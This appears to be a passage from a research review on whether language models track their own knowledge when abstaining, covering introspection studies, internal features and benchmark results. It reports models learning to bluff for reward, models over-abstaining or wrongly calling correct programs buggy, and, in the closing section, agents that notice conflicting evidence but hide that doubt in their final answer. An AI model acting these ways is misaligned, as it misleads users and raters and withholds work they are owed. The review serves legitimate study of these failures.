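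Just below that point, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. On logic puzzles where trying initially earned 95% as much as bluffing, all four runs recovered after an early fall because the models learned to produce more answers that the checker accepted. In control runs, the researchers rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving did not increase the reward, and all of these runs collapsed.

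When the checked reply earned three times the reward of bluffing, the models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models that came to rely on bluffing had not necessarily lost the relevant knowledge. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still read the right answer from that activity after training.

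## Tests of whether a model tracks its knowledge or only hedges more

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right, and training then makes it abstain on 500 of them. If it abstains at random, it keeps about 200 right answers and makes about 300 errors. If it abstains on 450 questions it would have got wrong and 50 it would have got right, it keeps 350 right answers and makes 150 errors.

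| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | −20 |
| Abstains at random | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% | −10 |
| Abstains mostly on its errors | 350 | 150 | 500 | 70% | 20 |

Errors fall in both cases, so fewer errors don't show that the model can tell which questions it would miss. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones doesn't show this either, because any model that is wrong more often than right can raise that score by abstaining at random, as this one does. The main index of AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses this subtraction. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of errors among all questions the model did not answer correctly. Random abstention would cut that rate from 100% to 37.5%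 in the example.

Accuracy on the questions the model still answers is more informative because random abstention leaves it at 40%, so TruthRL's gain on this measure is good evidence. But a model can also raise this accuracy with a crude rule.

Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about sport and half about television, and the model gets 350 of the sports questions and 50 of the television questions right. If it abstains on all the television questions, it gives 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones, as in the last row of the table. If it instead answers everything, stating 70% confidence on sport and 10% on television, its calibration is perfect. A right answer then carries higher confidence than a wrong one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half, which would be a respectable result in a published study. Yet within each topic its confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't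 distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such a model would decline to name the station that first showed *To Serve and Protect* even if that were one of the 50 television facts it knew.

### Tests that separate the cases

The topic rule avoids 450 errors, but it will fail on topics that training did not cover and on questions where the model knows more or less than it usually does about the topic. Tests can check for those failures.

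| Test | If the model tracks its knowledge | If it is only cautious, or follows a topic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a new domain | It still abstains mostly on questions it would miss | It abstains on nearly everything, nearly nothing or an arbitrary share |
| Reword the question | It abstains more on wordings it would get wrong | Its abstentions change without any matching change in accuracy |
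| Compare questions within one topic | It abstains more on those it would miss | It abstains equally often on all of them |
| Ask questions the model is known to get right | It seldom abstains | It abstains often |
| Train it on another model's labels | It learns less well than from its own | It learns about equally well |
| Supply the missing information | It starts to answer | It goes on abstaining |

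### New domains and new information

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran early versions of several of these tests at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from models with up to 52 billion parameters, then trained each model to predict, from the question alone, the chance that its answer would be right. The prediction came from an extra numerical output, not from the model's written text.

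The table gives discrimination scores for two versions of the largest model. One was trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on the word problems.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
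| School mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Every score beats guessing, so the model had learned something that carried over from trivia. The high score on arithmetic may mostly reflect the difficulty of the sums rather than anything specific to the model, since larger numbers are harder for almost any model. On the missing-word task, the model trained on trivia predicted failure almost everywhere. Its predictions separated known from unknown questions slightly, but if a developer had made it abstain whenever it predicted less than a 50% chance of success, it would have declined many questions it could have answered.

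Kadavath and colleagues also changed what the model could answer. The largest model gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the prediction rose to 78%. A rule based on topic alone would have given the same prediction both times. In a similar test with mathematics problems, useful hints raised the prediction more than misleading ones did, and hints from other problems lowered it, so the model was not just responding to a longer prompt.

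Transfer to a new domain is weak evidence that training worked if the model could already abstain sensibly without it. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, with "cannot answer" as one of its outputs. In one test on an unfamiliar dataset, the classifier scored 0.682, while the original model scored 0.702 with only a prompt that offered "cannot answer" as a third option.

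### Rewordings, and questions the model can answer

A model that tracks its knowledge may still abstain on one wording of a question and answer another, because its accuracy can depend on the wording. A researcher therefore has to check whether rewording that reduces abstentions also raises accuracy. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, rewording the questions removed most of the abstentions but added few right answers.

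Testing for over-abstention takes similar care, since it requires finding out what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model abstained about twice as often on unknown questions as on known ones, which is better than random but still withholds many right answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of fine-tuning can leave a model that abstains too much or one that still makes things up.

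### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

A model might predict its own errors well just by recognizing hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own result and tested it on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. They looked at trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

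| Average predicted chance of being right | Only A gets it right | Only B gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher predictions on the questions it could answer. If the predictions measured only how hard a question was, both models should have rated the two sets in the same order. But the gap was only about six percentage points. With a threshold anywhere near 50%, that would rarely be enough to decide correctly whether to answer.

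They also swapped the labels, training each model to predict what the other knew. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them (0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted A's equally well (0.863). A similar swap by Cheng and colleagues hurt Llama 2 more, but the borrowed labels were also more cautious than its own.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models and concluded that a model has little or no special knowledge of its own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When the models saw only the question, they did about equally well. For example, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. When the models also saw the answer being judged, Qwen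 was more accurate about both models, apparently because it knew more of the right answers.

The equal scores for predictions from the question alone are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right about as often as either model. Predictions with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in discrimination. In another comparison in the paper, Llama's confidence in its own answers, without special training, was 79.8% accurate by this measure but had a discrimination score of only 0.584.

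Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. They then used it to judge answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight. Its discrimination score was 0.876, against 0.853 for the same small model trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. A model's errors are therefore largely predictable from other models' errors. The predictor could read the answers in these tests, but when it saw only the question, training on records from many models still made it about two percentage points more accurate than training on records from one.

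When a model says "I don't know", a rater can't tell from the reply whether it knew the answer. But if a model's successes can be predicted from the outside, a program with records of many models' past answers could estimate from the question how likely the model was to know.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offered a way to reconcile these findings in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either the model's own internal activity as it read the question or another model's. Over all questions, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and on those questions, a signal that predicts one model's success predicts the other's equally well.

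A follow-up analysis covered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than another model's did, for all three of the main models and in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Mathematics questions showed no such advantage. One explanation is that the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from its structure, which any model can detect, whereas the difficulty of an obscure fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

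This selection of questions puts the outside model at a disadvantage. The two models always have opposite results, so any signal the outside model has about its own success misleads it about the other model's. But it would have no such signal if models held no private information, so the other model's advantage is still evidence of private information.

The private signal is weak, however. In a version of the test that included a larger model, judging by the paper's figures, a model's own activity scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on TriviaQA questions where models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues expected lower scores here because models tend to be less certain about such questions. But the rater most needs the hidden fact on these questions, which include the television example, where one model knows the station and the other doesn't.

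The researchers also cut the questions down to names and other nouns. The classifiers kept a substantial part of their ability to predict success on factual questions, so much of what looks like self-knowledge may be familiarity with the things a question mentions. A classifier that relies on this familiarity could predict well across topics but poorly within a single topic.

### Introspection experiments

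Evidence for privileged self-knowledge also comes from experiments that don't concern facts. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own replies, such as what the second character would be or whether the reply would be an even number. It also trained other models on the same records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the others did, which suggests that it drew on more than those records.

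On datasets held back from training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not bring it up to Llama's accuracy in predicting that behavior. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior through further training that included no hypothetical questions. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

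The ability did not extend to questions about longer replies, such as how long a reply would be or what a story's main character would be called. On these, models did no better than guessing the most common outcome. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether a hint or a challenge would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

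Even perfect self-prediction of this kind would not be enough for a model to tell when to abstain. The second character of a reply depends only on the reply, which the model might work out internally before answering, but Binder and colleagues point out that whether the reply is right also depends on the world. A model that always names the same wrong station could predict its answer perfectly without recognizing that it should abstain.

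Later work disputes whether the advantage is introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found models are better at predicting models that resemble them, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. The paper's own interpretation is that models do predict themselves best because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information. Even if a model predicts its own errors well only because it resembles itself, it is still better placed to predict them than a rater or a dissimilar reward model, so the distinction matters less for abstention.

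*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It cites a study in which a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

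### Internal signals for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside the model for a signal of what it knows. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to an invented film called *20 Angry Men*.

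The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected abstention. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's influence sharply reduced abstention. In another example, strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

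The features came from the base model, before any chat training, yet they controlled abstention in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the model already had. If so, feedback may only have to connect the words "I don't know" to a signal that pretraining has already produced, rather than create self-knowledge. That would help explain how fairly small sets of labels can teach a model to abstain on new questions.

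Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. It therefore answers when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when asked about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

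This error can also happen without tampering. Anthropic found that when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name may still suppress the default, and Claude then makes something up. This works much like the topic rule, but with names instead of topics. A model that has often seen *To Serve and Protect* might answer a question about its first broadcaster without having learned which station that was.

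Ferrando and colleagues' experiment could not show how common this is, because they discarded names the model knew only a little about. A stricter test would ask many questions about the same person or program and check whether the model abstains only on the facts it doesn't know. The researchers also found other features that seemed to represent uncertainty and predicted wrong answers, so familiarity with a name may not be the only signal available.

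### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

Published results for released models rarely show what a model would have answered if it had not abstained. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination at least compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

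Per 100 questions, the newer model abstained 51 more times than the older one but gave only two fewer right answers. If both models knew the same facts, about 4% of the answers it withheld would have been right. If it had abstained at random, it would have given about 12 fewer right answers instead of two.

But they are different models, and the newer one may know more. Suppose it would have got 30% right if it had answered everything. Then eight of its 52 abstentions (15%) would have been right answers, compared with about 16 if it had abstained at random. Its abstentions would be no better than random only if it could have got 46% right, nearly twice o4-mini's score. That seems unlikely for a model of this kind, so it probably was selective, but we can't tell from this comparison how selective it was. We could estimate that directly by requiring the same model to answer the questions it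 had declined.

### Released models in late 2026

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 released models on 3,000 questions in August 2026. The questions were split equally among four types: invented people, places or works; events after the models' training data ended; obscure but real facts; and values that the researchers had blanked out of a document. The table shows six of the models, with shares calculated from the paper's scores. "Right" and "wrong" include only unhedged answers.

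| Model | Abstained or hedged | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 9.0% | 54.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 12% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most cautious of the 14 models, but Claude 5 Sonnet's unhedged answers were correct about twice as often as Haiku's. Claude 5 Sonnet also gave as many correct answers as DeepSeek V4 and half as many wrong ones. We would expect this if Claude 5 Sonnet were better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, although differences in knowledge could also explain it.

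The benchmark is a weaker test of whether a model tracks its own knowledge than its title suggests. Half of the questions ask about invented things or blanked-out values and have no right answer for any model, so a model can do well on them by recognizing the kind of question. Questions about obscure facts produced 83% of the right answers, and the researchers did not check how many of these facts a model knew but declined to give.

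They did run such a check on the documents. The models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the versions with a value blanked out, and gave the correct value 99.2% of the time when it was restored, so they weren't simply refusing every question. But this skill may not carry over to gaps in a model's own memory. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents but tenth on the invented names.

The labels call for some caution because a program assigned them by fixed rules. When two people relabeled 560 of the replies, they found that the program had understated abstention and hedging by about 14 percentage points on average. The error was smaller for the Claude models, which inflated their lead, but all four still took the top four places under the human labels. The test also barred replies that used extended reasoning, which excluded some newer models.

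Şenol and colleagues separately asked each model how confident it was. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest rate of abstaining or hedging, yet it had the second-best calibration on the answers it gave. Across the 14 models, the researchers found no reliable link between caution and calibration, though a moderate link could easily go undetected with so few models. The newer model scored higher overall in all four pairs where they could compare a model with its successor. The average gain was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

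Benchmarks can also give opposite results on whether models abstain too little or too much. On AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of mostly unanswerable or underspecified questions, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* used questions that had answers and found too much abstention. It argues that both results are consistent with training signals that don't distinguish between a model that can't answer and one that can but abstains because the prompt offers that option. It attributes part of the problem to raters, who don't see the model's reasoning when they label an abstention and so reward both kinds alike.

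To distinguish a model that tracks its knowledge from one that only hedges more, a test needs both answerable questions and questions that call for abstention, preferably matched in topic and difficulty. If every question called for abstention, a model that never answers anything would get full marks, and if every question were answerable, the test would favor a model that never abstains.

### Agents that notice a problem and don't report it

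Many models now work as agents, which search, run programs and take many steps before replying. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit uncertainty when their evidence conflicts, in *Accurate but Not Humble*. In one part, agents received two passages that either agreed or contradicted each other. Accuracy for an agent built on GPT-5 fell from 58.4% with consistent passages to 3.2% with conflicting ones.

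An AI judge read each agent's intermediate steps and final answer separately. Some of the more accurate agents explicitly recognized a conflict in their intermediate steps, then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any doubt. Someone who rated only the final answer could not tell that the agent had noticed the conflict.

The researchers also tried a prompt meant to make agents more open about uncertainty. It often made them admit doubt more frequently, but also often made them less accurate on the task. Their measure of admitted doubt covers only wrong final answers, so an agent that expressed doubt about everything would score 100%. The same measure for right answers would show whether the prompt made agents doubt their errors in particular or only hedge more.
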